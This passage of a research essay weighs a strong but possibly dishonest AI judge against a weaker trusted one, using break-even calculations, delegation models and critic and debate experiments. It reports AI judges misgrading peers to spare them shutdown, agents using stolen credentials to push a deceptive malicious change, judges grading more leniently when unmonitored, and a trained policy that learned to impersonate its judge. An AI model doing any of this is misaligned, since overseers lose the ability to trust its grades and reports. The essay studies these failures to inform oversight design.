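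The replication casts doubt on another popular interpretation, that AI models protect one another. When the peer was instead a human employee who would be fired for a low score, the four models tested still graded inaccurately and were about as lenient as they were with an AI. They seem to have been reluctant to have a colleague removed, whether human or AI.

Whether real work would trigger the same behaviour matters more to someone choosing a judge than whether the model was playing a part. Most grading prompts don't mention a friendship or a threat of shutdown, so deliberate misgrading is probably far rarer in ordinary benchmark scoring than in the staged tests. The risk is higher when a judge reviews an agent's transcripts for misconduct, because the judge may recognize a model from its own family and can easily guess that an unfavourable verdict will have consequences. Prompt writers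 can easily leave out the graded model's identity, any history it shares with the judge and the consequences of the grade, although a capable judge may infer some of them.

### An investigation that relied on an untrusted judge

When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, people couldn't have read the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts in the time available (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge for much of the analysis, although about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of that model. Almost all the others were instances of an internal OpenAI research model.

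The Sol agents, which often managed large teams of sub-agents, searched for patterns and picked out passages for people to inspect. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators tried to spot-check this work, but passages were hard to interpret without a lot of context, and the reports often didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators therefore had to defer substantially to Sol.

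Some of Sol's errors seem to come simply from a lack of skill. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft figure, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The investigators took a while to notice some of these errors and expect that others remain. They add that METR had already found AI agents unreliable and prone to poor judgement at this kind of analysis, citing its May 2026 risk report.

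Sol's leniency towards the agents it reviewed is harder to classify. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with an innocuous description. Sol's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second Sol agent review the episode, it said the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Lack of skill, favouritism or deliberate misgrading could each explain these accounts. Wijk and colleagues saw no straightforward lie and had no specific evidence that either Sol agent had understated the deception on purpose.

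They did not conclude that Sol was honest. Sol had knowingly taken part in unwanted activity during the incident, and they thought reading the transcripts might make collusion with other agents more salient to it. They noticed no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred."

The choice of Sol still seems defensible. Wijk and colleagues believe that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but that investigating by hand would have been completely infeasible. An older, better-trusted judge would probably have done even worse with transcripts of that length. But the investigation had no way to distinguish the possible causes of Sol's lenient grading. Researchers could, for example, give Sol transcripts in which people had already identified deceptive acts, and present the agent sometimes as an OpenAI model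 and sometimes as another company's. If Sol missed the deception equally often in both versions, loyalty to other OpenAI models would be a less likely explanation.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a developer tests a judge on 300 faulty outputs and it doesn't misgrade any of them. If it misgraded a share *r* of such outputs at random, the chance of this result would be (1 − *r*)<sup>300</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For *n* checks without a misgrade, a good approximation is:

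highest plausible rate = 3 / *n*

One misgrade in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. These figures assume the checks are independent. Three hundred variations on ten basic faults give much less evidence, because a judge that passes one variation will probably pass the others.

The faults should also be ones that the judge can reliably detect. In the running example, the strong judge misses 10% of faults by mistake, so it would miss about 30 of 300 typical ones, and a few deliberate misgrades would go unnoticed among them. The developer can avoid this by first selecting faults that the judge always catches when nothing depends on the grade. A random batch of ordinary outputs would contain too few faults for this test. At a fault rate of 1%, 300 outputs contain only about three, and a judge that passes 63% of faults would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

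These estimates assume that the judge can't tell a check from real work. The following table shows the highest plausible rate of misgrading in real work after a perfect result on the checks, if the judge recognizes some of them and grades those honestly.

| Faulty outputs checked | Judge recognizes no checks | Judge recognizes 90% of checks | Judge recognizes all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95% | No limit |
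| 300 | 1.0% | 9.9% | No limit |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | No limit |

If the judge recognizes 90% of the checks, the developer needs ten times as many to get the same limit. If it recognizes all of them, no number of checks is enough. OpenAI found that more capable models are better at recognizing tests, so the last column is a bigger concern for the strong judge than for the weak one.

Potter and colleagues tested for this behaviour under two conditions. In one, the judge learned that the company would review its decisions and retrain or replace any evaluator that broke the rules. In the other, it learned that nobody was monitoring the evaluation. If a judge misgrades more often in the second condition, its clean test results are little evidence that it grades honestly. Training can apparently increase this tendency. The replication followed the open model OLMo-3-7B through three stages of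 training after pretraining, and its total rate of misbehaviour barely changed (16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%). But weight copying fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while misbehaviour that depended on the absence of monitoring rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. This result comes from only one small model, but a developer who had looked only for weight copying would have thought that training had solved most of the problem.

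The surest way to keep the judge from recognizing checks is to verify a random sample of its real work, drawn after it has finished grading. But at a fault rate of 1%, finding 300 faults this way would take about 30,000 verified labels. Planted faults require far less labeling but are easier to recognize. A sensible compromise is to use many planted faults and a smaller random sample of real work, and to test whether people or another model can tell the two apart. If they can, the judge probably can too.

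### Stating the risk as a range

No test can provide the probability that a judge will misgrade on purpose, so the developer has to estimate how plausible it was before testing and then decide how much the results should change that estimate. A range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure and lets other people see which assumption to dispute.

Suppose that, before any tests, a developer thinks there is a 2% to 20% chance that the strong judge would deliberately pass at least 5% of the serious faults in a particular kind of work. The judge then gets a perfect result on 300 planted faults. If it couldn't recognize the checks, a judge that misgraded 5% of the time would have had practically no chance of this result, and the risk would drop to almost zero. But suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that such a judge would recognize the whole test and behave. Using Bayes'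 theorem, with *q* as the probability before the test and *d* as the chance that a misgrading judge recognizes it:

probability after a clean test = *qd* / (*qd* + 1 − *q*)

With *d* at 0.5, the range falls from 2–20% to about 1–11%. Running 3,000 checks instead of 300 would barely lower it further, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the judge recognized the test. With *d* at 0.9, the range falls only to about 1.8–18%. Once a few hundred checks have come back clean, the developer should spend any further effort on making the checks harder to recognize.

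The starting range is the weakest part of the estimate, and there is no formula for it. A figure near the bottom seems reasonable for benchmark scoring with reference answers and no mention of consequences. A higher figure is appropriate if the judge reviews its own family for misconduct, if it has inflated scores in staged tests, or if related models have deceived their developers in real work. The rate from a staged test is the wrong starting figure because it measures how often a model misgrades in a situation designed to tempt it. Starting from zero because nobody has caught the judge lying would also be a mistake.

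The developer also needs a range for how many faults the judge would pass if it did misgrade on purpose. A judge that passed half of all serious faults would be relatively easy to catch, but a sample of grades might never reveal one that passed only a few very dangerous outputs. The developer uses both ranges to weigh this risk against the weak judge's unintentional errors.

A usable estimate might read: "There is a 1–11% chance that this version of the judge, at this reasoning setting and with this prompt, deliberately passes at least 5% of serious faults in our agents' transcripts. The low end applies if staged misgrading rarely carries over to real work, and the high end if it often does. For both, we assumed an even chance that a dishonest judge would have recognized our 300 checks." The estimate should also list what would change it, such as a single confirmed deliberate misgrade, a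 difference between monitored and unmonitored grading, or a new version of the model. Agreement with another judge is weak evidence here because the two may share the same errors.

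## Comparing honest errors with possible deliberate misgrading

The developer now has a measured loss of accuracy and a rough range for the risk of deliberate misgrading. To compare them, the developer can work out how likely deliberate misgrading would have to be for both judges to let through the same expected harm.

### The break-even probability

Take one faulty output and count the harm from an average miss as 1. The weak judge's expected loss is then its miss rate, *m*<sub>w</sub>. The strong judge has a miss rate of *m*<sub>s</sub> if it is honest. With probability *p* it is dishonest, meaning that it misgrades on purpose. It then passes a share *m*<sub>d</sub> of faults, each *k* times as harmful as an average miss. (Here *p* is no longer the share of outputs that are faulty.)

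- expected loss with the weak judge = *m*<sub>w</sub>
- expected loss with the strong judge = (1 − *p*) *m*<sub>s</sub> + *p* *k* *m*<sub>d</sub>

Setting these equal and solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

*p*\* = (*m*<sub>w</sub> − *m*<sub>s</sub>) / (*k* *m*<sub>d</sub> − *m*<sub>s</sub>)

The numerator is the accuracy given up by using the weak judge, and the denominator is the extra harm if the strong judge turns out to be dishonest. The strong judge has the lower expected loss when its probability of being dishonest is below *p*\*, and the weak judge does when that probability is above *p*\*.

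In the running example, the miss rates are 30% and 10%. If a dishonest judge would pass every fault and a deliberate pass is as bad as an honest miss, *p*\* is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 22%. If a deliberate pass is ten times as bad as an honest miss, *p*\* is 0.2 / 9.9, or about 2%.

| Harm of a deliberate pass (*k*) | Dishonest judge passes all faults | Passes half | Passes a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
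| 1 | 22% | 50% | Strong judge always better |
| 10 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

In the top right cell, the strong judge does better even if it is certain to misgrade, because it would pass 20% of faults while the weak judge passes 30%.

The earlier estimate of the risk was 1–11%. If *k* is 1, that whole range is below the break-even risk of 22%, so the strong judge is the better choice. If *k* is 10 and a dishonest judge would pass everything, the break-even risk is 2%, and most of the range is above it, which favors the weak judge. But the estimate was for a judge that deliberately passes at least 5% of serious faults. If the judge passes exactly 5% on purpose and honestly misses a tenth of the rest, then even at an 11% risk, each deliberate pass would have to be about 36 times as bad as an average miss before the weak judge became the better choice.

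The formula assumes there is no chance that the trusted judge misgrades on purpose, which is too optimistic. If that judge has a 1% chance of deliberately passing everything and *k* is 10, the break-even probability *p*\* for the strong judge rises from 2% to 3%. Small models also sometimes inflated grades in the staged tests, so the developer should include this correction whenever *p*\* is only a few percent.

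### Adding false alarms

The weak judge in the example also raises more false alarms. Let *c* be the cost of a false alarm as a fraction of the harm from an average miss, *s* the number of sound outputs for each faulty one, and *f*<sub>w</sub> and *f*<sub>s</sub> the two false-alarm rates. If a dishonest judge flags sound outputs as often as an honest one, the break-even probability becomes:

*p*\* = (*m*<sub>w</sub> − *m*<sub>s</sub> + *s* *c* (*f*<sub>w</sub> − *f*<sub>s</sub>)) / (*k* *m*<sub>d</sub> − *m*<sub>s</sub>)

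There are 99 sound outputs for each faulty one, so the weak judge raises about two extra false alarms per fault. If a false alarm is a hundredth as bad as a miss, *p*\* rises only from 22% to 24% when *k* is 1. If it is a tenth as bad, *p*\* roughly doubles, to 44% when *k* is 1 and 4% when *k* is 10. A tenth is plausible when each flag takes an engineer an afternoon to investigate and the typical fault is a minor bug, but it is far too high if the faults are security breaches.

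### How much worse a deliberate pass can be

*k* affects the answer more than anything else in the formula, and no experiment measures it. Only something that makes deliberate passes worse than honest ones can raise *k*, so high stakes alone don't. If every missed fault costs a million dollars instead of a thousand, both judges' losses grow by the same factor and *p*\* doesn't change.

A dishonest judge might deliberately pass only the worst faults. Suppose the worst 5% of faults cause half of all the harm. A judge that passed all of those on purpose, and honestly missed a tenth of the others, would let through 55% of the total harm, and *p*\* would be 44%. If it passed every fault, *p*\* would be 22%. Severity alone can't push *p*\* any lower in this example, because a judge can't let through more than all of the harm. Careful selection is still dangerous because tests are unlikely to reveal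 it.

A stronger reason for a high *k* is that honest judges often get more than one chance. An agent that steals credentials may do it again next week, and a dangerous habit will show up in many outputs. If the judge's errors are independent, an honest judge with a miss rate of 30% will miss the same problem three times in a row only 2.7% of the time. A judge that passes the problem on purpose can do so every time. With *n* chances to catch a problem, where catching it once is enough, and a dishonest judge that always passes it:

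*p*\* = (*m*<sub>w</sub><sup>*n*</sup> − *m*<sub>s</sub><sup>*n*</sup>) / (1 − *m*<sub>s</sub><sup>*n*</sup>)

| Chances to catch the problem | Weak judge misses every time | Strong judge misses every time, if honest | Break-even probability | Equivalent *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 22% | 1 |
| 2 | 9% | 1% | 8.1% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.1% | 2.6% | 7.8 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 0.001% | 0.24% | 83 |

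Slightly more than three independent chances therefore give the developer a *k* of about 10. Repetition also removes most of the strong judge's advantage, since two honest judges will both almost certainly catch the problem eventually.

This depends heavily on the weak judge's errors being independent. A judge that never recognizes invented citations will miss them every time, so extra chances don't help. If 30% of problems are of a kind the weak judge always misses, and 10% are of a kind the strong judge always misses, *p*\* stays at 22% however many chances they get. The developer can test for independence by giving the weak judge several different examples of each problem and counting how often it misses all of them.

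Copies of a model have the same parameters, so a second copy that reviews the first one's grades will probably also pass any bad work the first deliberately passed. A developer who treats the second copy as an independent check may therefore overestimate the chance of catching deliberate misgrading.

Deliberate misgrades can also escape correction. A judge can invent a technical justification, as Gemini 3 Pro did in a staged test, and a person who reads it may accept a grade they would have questioned without the justification. A few targeted misgrades also hardly change the average measured on a random verified sample.

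In routine scoring, *k* should be close to 1. A wrongly passed answer on a public benchmark raises a score by the same amount whether the judge was confused or dishonest, and others can rerun the test with another judge. *k* should also be close to 1 for decisions that a developer can reverse once users or automatic tests reveal a fault, provided the judge cannot affect whether anyone checks. A judge with nothing to gain has no reason to selectively pass the worst faults or write misleading justifications. It also has less reason to misgrade, so *p* should be lower.

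### Expected loss, worst case or a cap

The break-even formula minimizes expected loss, so only the average of a range of probabilities affects the result. If the developer thinks the probability that the strong judge is dishonest is equally likely to be 1% or 11%, the average is 6%. With *k* at 10 and a dishonest judge that passes everything, the strong judge's expected loss is then about 0.69 per fault, compared with 0.30 for the weak judge. Choosing the strong judge lowers expected loss by 0.10 per fault if the true probability is 1%, but raises it by 0.89 if it is 11%.

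*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies expected loss to the more general question of when to hand a decision to an AI system that is better informed but may have different goals. In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she always opens it, she earns 2 on average. Bob knows one value that isn't in the box, but he overvalues opening it by 4 half the time and undervalues it by 3 the other half. If Bob decides, Alice earns about 1.92 on average. Without his bias, she would earn about 2.33. His knowledge therefore adds about 0.33 to her average, but his bias reduces it by about 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

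Herrmann and colleagues also prove that handing every decision to an agent requires near-perfect agreement with its goals, while handing over one kind of decision can be sensible despite considerable disagreement. A developer should therefore choose a judge separately for each use, since one that is good enough for scoring benchmarks may still be unsuitable for reviewing misconduct.

Under a worst-case rule, the developer ignores probabilities and picks the judge whose worst outcome is less bad. If the strong judge is dishonest and passes everything, its loss is at least 1 per fault, while the weak judge's is 0.3. The developer therefore picks the weak judge even if the chance that the strong judge is dishonest is one in a million. The rule also can't decide between the judges once the developer accepts that the weak judge might be dishonest, because their worst cases are then equally bad.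 The rule makes sense only when the developer has no idea what *p* is and a dishonest judge could do something unacceptable.

As a compromise, the developer can set a cap, deciding in advance to use the more accurate judge only if the top of the estimated range is below some limit, such as 2%. An outsider can easily check whether the developer followed this rule, and nobody can weaken it later by arguing that the strong judge is very useful. But the limit is arbitrary unless it comes from a calculation like the one above. In the running example, a 2% cap implies that a deliberate pass is about ten times as bad as an average miss. A developer who thinks the ratio is closer to 1 gives up accuracy unnecessarily by using that cap.

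The cap should also apply to the judge as a whole. If 50 unrelated judges make one decision each, and each has a 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one is dishonest is about 40%. If one judge makes all 50 decisions, the chance stays at 1%, but a dishonest judge could misgrade all 50.

We think expected loss is the best rule for most uses, with a cap for the few where dishonesty could be disastrous. When the range for *p* includes *p*\*, the developer should first try to move *p*\* by getting a second, independent check or limiting what depends on the judge's grades. This is often easier than narrowing the range, because more tests provide little evidence if the judge can recognize them.

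### The best case for each judge

Supporters of the strong judge can point out that the weak judge is certain to pass some dangerous faults. In the running example, it will miss about 20 more faults in every 10,000 outputs than the strong judge would if it graded honestly. If each of those faults can hurt somebody, a developer who chooses the weak judge is accepting real injuries to guard against dishonesty that is only a possibility. Nobody has yet shown a judge deliberately passing a dangerous fault in ordinary grading. Trusting the weak judge may also do harm if people stop checking the work it passes.

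This is a good argument when *k* is close to 1. Otherwise, we can't decide just by noting that one loss is certain, because a sure loss of 20 faults is the same expected loss as a 2% chance of losing 1,000.

The weak judge has the advantage that the developer knows roughly how many faults it misses and can compensate without needing its cooperation. Verified labels can correct the estimate of the overall fault rate, reference answers may remove many of the errors, and people can concentrate on the kinds of output the judge is known to grade poorly. By contrast, the probability that the strong judge is dishonest rests largely on a guess made before testing, and an organization under pressure to release a product will find it easy to guess low. The weak judge is much less attractive, though, if its errors are systematic or if nobody pays for the extra checks.

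### Loyal advisers and competent ones

Economists and political scientists have studied a similar choice between loyal and competent subordinates. The best-known model is in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011). *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) summarizes it as saying that competent advisers make a regime more stable but may also make rebellion more likely, so rulers in fragile regimes tend to appoint loyal but less competent people.

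Egorov and Sonin give a newer version in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026). A ruler doesn't know whether she is vulnerable to being overthrown, so she appoints a lieutenant to find out. His competence is the probability that his information is right, from one half (no better than a coin toss) to one. He may sympathize with the opposition, in which case he may falsely tell her that she is safe. A competent lieutenant knows when this lie would bring her down, but an incompetent one can't be sure, so he stays loyal even if he sympathizes just as much. When the ruler has more to lose, she chooses less competent lieutenants and makes worse decisions.

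In the model, competent lieutenants are no more inclined to betray the ruler than incompetent ones, but they are better at judging when betrayal would work. A stronger AI judge could likewise be riskier than a weaker one without being more inclined to misgrade, because it is better at telling when nobody is checking.

Egorov and Sonin's historical examples, however, favor choosing a competent adviser. They include Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and Nicholas II's entry into the First World War, disasters they attribute to advisers who failed to warn of the consequences, not to treason. Rulers who worried too much about loyalty got bad advice. A developer could make the same mistake by assuming that every capable judge is likely to misgrade deliberately.

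Research on delegation offers another rule, the "ally principle", under which a principal should choose the agent whose goals are closest to her own. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) explains that the principle holds in standard models when the agents are fully informed and differ only in their goals, but can fail when they differ in capacity, as two judges of unequal accuracy do. Empirical tests of the principle have been indirect, with mixed results. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) found that the principal prefers an amateur agent to an expert when bias is intermediate.

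Migrow and colleagues model a leader who chooses between an aligned adviser with poor information and a biased one with good information. She has to estimate a number between 0 and 1, and an adviser's bias is how far from the truth he would like her decision to be. The better-informed adviser reports honestly as long as his bias is no more than 1/8, because a lie would push her decision further than he wants. She then prefers him if advice is cheap enough. If his bias is larger, his reports carry no information and she switches to the aligned adviser. A small difference in goals can therefore do no harm, so a judge doesn't have to be perfectly aligned. Consulting both advisers can backfire, because each report then moves her decision less and a lie no longer pushes it further than the biased adviser wants.

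That threshold can't be used for AI judges, because it assumes the leader knows the adviser's bias. Migrow and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension. Herrmann and colleagues note that the classic models also make it, and that it is unrealistic for AI systems. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) says that economic models take the agent's goals as given, and treats conveying the principal's goals to the agent as part of the problem. A developer can retrain a judge, but this may only teach it to behave when monitored.

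Human advisers also have wages and careers, and they can fear punishment. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the winner of the power struggle learns what the ruler's lieutenant knew, and a ruler who survives pays him only if he was honest. A developer may never learn that a judge misgraded, and has no obvious way to reward it for honesty. However, a developer can easily test a judge 3,000 times, while a ruler can't stage that many crises to test a candidate before appointing him.

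The source of the danger may also differ. In these models, the lieutenant helps an outside opposition. Gehlbach, a political scientist, describes work in progress with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja in which the agent can try to replace the principal, which is closer to a judge that serves its own ends. Disloyalty can also be passive. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* points out that an army can betray a dictator without staging a coup, by failing to put down an uprising. A judge that quietly reviews transcripts less thoroughly would be disloyal in much the same way.

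Sonin himself called the 2011 paper a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013) and wrote that such models are often impractical for precise estimates. The literature helps identify what could make a competent judge dangerous, but it can't provide a value for *p* or *k*.

### Which judge suits which use

The table below applies the break-even calculation to four uses. The probabilities are illustrative. A dishonest judge is assumed to pass every fault, and false alarms are assumed to do no harm. The weaker judge misses 30% of faults and the stronger one 10%, except for the training reward, where the rates are the 98% and 54% that Wang measured late in training with judges of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. For the training reward, *k* is 10, on the assumption that a dishonest judge could choose which faults the policy learns. For misconduct and release,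 the judges' honest errors are assumed to be independent.

| Use | Assumptions | Assumed *p* | Break-even *p*\* | Judge favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | One grade per answer; *k* = 1 | 1% | 22% | Strong, unless correcting the weak judge's score with verified labels is cheap |
| Training reward | Late-training miss rates; *k* = 10 | 3% | 4.7% | Strong, narrowly; weak if *k* is above about 15 |
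| Misconduct review | Three chances to catch an agent that repeats its behaviour | 1–11% | 2.6% | Weak over most of the range |
| Release decision | Any one of five examples of a dangerous fault would stop the release | 1% | 0.24% | Weak; strong if the weak judge can't recognize that kind of fault |

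## Giving the weaker judge critiques written by a stronger model

When the comparison favours the weak judge, the developer can still use the strong model as a critic without letting it decide any grades. The strong model reads each output and writes critiques, each arguing that the output contains a particular flaw. The trusted judge checks whether each flaw is real and then grades the output.

In the running example, the weak judge misses 30 of the 100 faults and the strong model misses 10. Suppose the weak judge also misses all 10 of those. An honest strong model can then point out the other 20, and if the weak judge confirms 80% of them, it catches 16 more faults. But critics also report flaws that don't exist. On its own, the weak judge passes 9,405 sound outputs. If the critic claims to find a flaw in 10% of these, and the judge wrongly believes 20% of the claims, there are 188 more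 false alarms. In general:

- extra faults caught = faults the judge misses alone × share the critic points out × share the judge confirms = 30 × 2/3 × 0.8 = 16
- extra false alarms = sound outputs the judge passes alone × share with an invented flaw × share the judge believes = 9,405 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 188

On these assumptions, the developer recovers 16 of the 20 extra faults it would miss by choosing the weak judge, but gets 683 false alarms instead of 495. The main attraction is that a dishonest critic can do less damage than a dishonest judge. A strong judge that passed everything would miss all 100 faults. If a strong critic mentioned none of them, the weak judge would still catch the 70 it finds by itself, as long as it read as carefully as it would without critiques.

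### When checking a flaw is easier than finding it

Critiques help only if the judge can check a stated flaw more easily than it can find one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) uses some artificial tasks with this property. In one, a model's answer has to satisfy every logical condition in a list. A judge looking for a fault may have to test the answer against every condition, but if a critique names a condition that the answer breaks, the judge only has to test that one.

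Many real faults have short proofs that a weaker judge can check. A critic can give an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can run the program on it. In a transcript of a million tokens, a critic can quote the line where an agent edited its own scoring function. Other faults have no short proof. A research plan may be weak because of many small misjudgements, and a critic that says so gives the judge little to check.

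A critique can show the judge that an output is faulty. When a critic reports no flaws, the output may still be faulty, because the critic may have found a flaw and withheld it. A dishonest critic can also invent flaws, either to get good outputs rejected or to distract the judge from a real problem.

### Early experiments with human judges

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize what a passage says about a topic and to criticize such summaries. People found about 50% more flaws when they had the model's critiques. When people had written deliberately misleading summaries, readers with critiques were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw. Larger models generally wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticize.

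In the same experiments, Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could describe the flaw. They found no clear sign that this gap was closing as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques." Nothing suggests that these models were hiding anything, so a critic's failure to mention a flaw is not proof of dishonesty.

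In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then rated critiques partly by whether they mentioned the bug, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on the ratings. CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

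CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. Critics that invented more bugs were more likely to catch real ones, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the right one. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more thorough reviews than people without help, and reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone. This is encouraging for pairing a trusted judge with an unreliable critic, though a weak AI judge may be worse than an experienced programmer at rejecting invented bugs.

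McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a reviewer had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" examples. These figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only examples the critic flagged, but they show that it could direct reviewers to mistakes, even though most of the examples weren't code. The code in the main experiments was short, and McAleese and colleagues warn that real bugs can be spread over many lines and hard to explain.

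### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two strong models argue for different answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticizes it, and a weaker judge decides. In consultancy, one strong model argues alone. Consultancy is a useful comparison because it resembles a common situation where a model explains its own work and nobody challenges the explanation.

The first strong results came from tasks where the judge lacked information. MATS, a research training programme, summarizes an experiment in which two LLMs debated the answers to questions about a text that only they could see. LLM judges chose correctly 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for simple baselines. The debate helped partly by supplying quotations from the text, which is no benefit to a judge that can read the whole output.

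*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate also helps when the judge has all the information but reasons less well. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated 128 two-answer questions from each of nine sets. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The table below compares debate with the judge answering alone.

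| Judge | Judge can't see the article | Judge sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the questions in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge (second column), debate helped at most one of the four judges. The weakest judge was apparently too weak to follow the arguments, and the strongest was the same model as the debaters, so it had little to learn from them. Even when the judge lacked the article, providing the article worked better than debate. A developer should give the judge any missing material before adding critics.

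Kenton and colleagues also tested letting the strong model choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced whether the model had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In debate, the judge was somewhat less likely to accept a right answer but much more likely to reject a wrong one. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an earlier AI judge that believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. Letting a model explain its work to the judge evaluating it is therefore risky unless another model can object.

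Training the judge may help. In a small later experiment, researchers had GPT-4o debate the correct answer to difficult exam questions against a plausible wrong one. They fine-tuned two weaker judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, on some of these debates. Both were about 6 percentage points more accurate than judges fine-tuned on the same questions without debates. GPT-3.5 got no benefit from debate without this training. However, the training needs verified labels, and a developer who retrains a trusted judge has to check again that it can be trusted.

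### Which judges benefit from a critic

More recent experiments show more clearly when a critic helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The same model, acting as a critic, argued for or against each answer, and a weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its answer and there was no critic.

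The results below use macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached the right verdict.

| Strong model | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
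| Gemini 3.1 Pro (logic) | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (logic) | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b (code) | gpt-oss-20b | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's argument instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that critiques help only when both conditions hold. There were only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it is hard to know which matters more. The first gain in the table also depends on the prompt's wording, since it fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

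Where debate helped, it reduced the judge's miss rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed its false-alarm rate. That is better than the tradeoff assumed in the running example, where 16 more catches came with 188 more false alarms, although those figures depend on faults being rare. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Adding rebuttals changed the verdict in at most 6% of cases and didn't improve accuracy, so a developer who only wants a grade can stop after the first critique.

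In the successful pairs, the judge's accuracy ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge may have been adopting the critic's opinion in addition to checking its claims. Most of the critic's errors were wrong answers it had endorsed. If an honest critic's endorsement can reassure the judge, a dishonest critic's endorsement can too. We therefore think an untrusted critic should only report flaws and never endorse an output.

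### Critics in training

A model trained on a judge's grades may learn to fool the judge, and a critic could make that harder. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. In one version the judge read only the solution, and in another it also read a critique written by the model being trained. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in favour of the solution, and the critic's reward was the share against.

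Without a critic, the policy's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With one, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between them, or 45% of the gap. Avoiding the later fall is probably more useful than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without verified labels can't tell when to stop training. The policy without a critic learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and almost all of its solutions contained them by 60% of the way through training.

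The critic learned to exploit the judge too. When critiques could be any length, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time, even against correct solutions. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but made subtle errors harder to explain. The researchers think a critic will learn to fool the judge unless the developer restricts it. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the policy's accuracy rose but the critic still exploited the judge with false complaints.

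In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested a less resource-intensive substitute for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions and critiques for each problem, and the group picked the solutions that weaker judges scored highest. On programming problems without a critic, this selection made the chosen solutions less accurate, as the judge was increasingly fooled. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the most persuasive critiques as well made no significant difference, so an ordinary prompted critic seemed to be enough.

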